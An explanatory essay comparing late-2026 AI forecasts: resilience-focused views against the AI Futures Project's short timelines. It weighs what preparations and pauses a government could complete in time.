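Forecasters often express their views on AI as timelines, meaning estimates of when it will reach certain abilities. On the same day in November 2026, two groups published opposing views of how AI will change society.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond making the models safe. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better protected whether an attack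 comes in 2027 or 2037.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* likewise presents resilience as an alternative to extraordinary measures such as restricting which models companies may release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Even a plan that works on any timeline needs funding, and it is easy to postpone when the timeline is uncertain.

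The Glasswing figures partly support Kapoor and colleagues. AI found possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for a reviewer or a maintainer, so slow organisations may delay the benefits of AI more than they delay its misuse.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast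 as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group considers it urgent to pause or slow development, because companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

If they are right, many preparations cannot finish in time. From November 2026, a government had about 13 months until the end of 2027. It could hire contractors in three months or expand a flaw-fixing team in twelve. It could not replace outdated hospital software if that took eight years, though with more time this might be one of the most valuable ways to build resilience. A $2 billion replacement that would prevent $10 billion in harm, but only if finished before the danger arrived, would be worth starting if the chance of having at least eight years was above 20%.

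The forecasts have moved a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened only slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). At that point, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they estimated in November.

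A government that planned around a single date would have had to change its plans more than once that year, which is a good reason not to rely on one forecast. But forecasts are still useful. These revisions brought the dates closer, so a government that ignored them could have started a project too late to finish it in time.

The two groups could use some of the same evidence. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models to get early warning of rapid progress. A success would support the shorter timelines. Another failure would be weaker evidence against them, because AI can speed up human researchers considerably before it can work alone.

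Three-month preparations against attacks can finish on either timeline, so the case for them does not depend on who is right and rests mainly on their cost. The value of a pause, however, depends on how much time remains. A one-year pause almost doubles the time available to prepare if only 13 months remain, but adds only a tenth if ten years remain. A government considering a pause therefore needs at least a rough idea of how much time is left and how much more it could prepare with another year.
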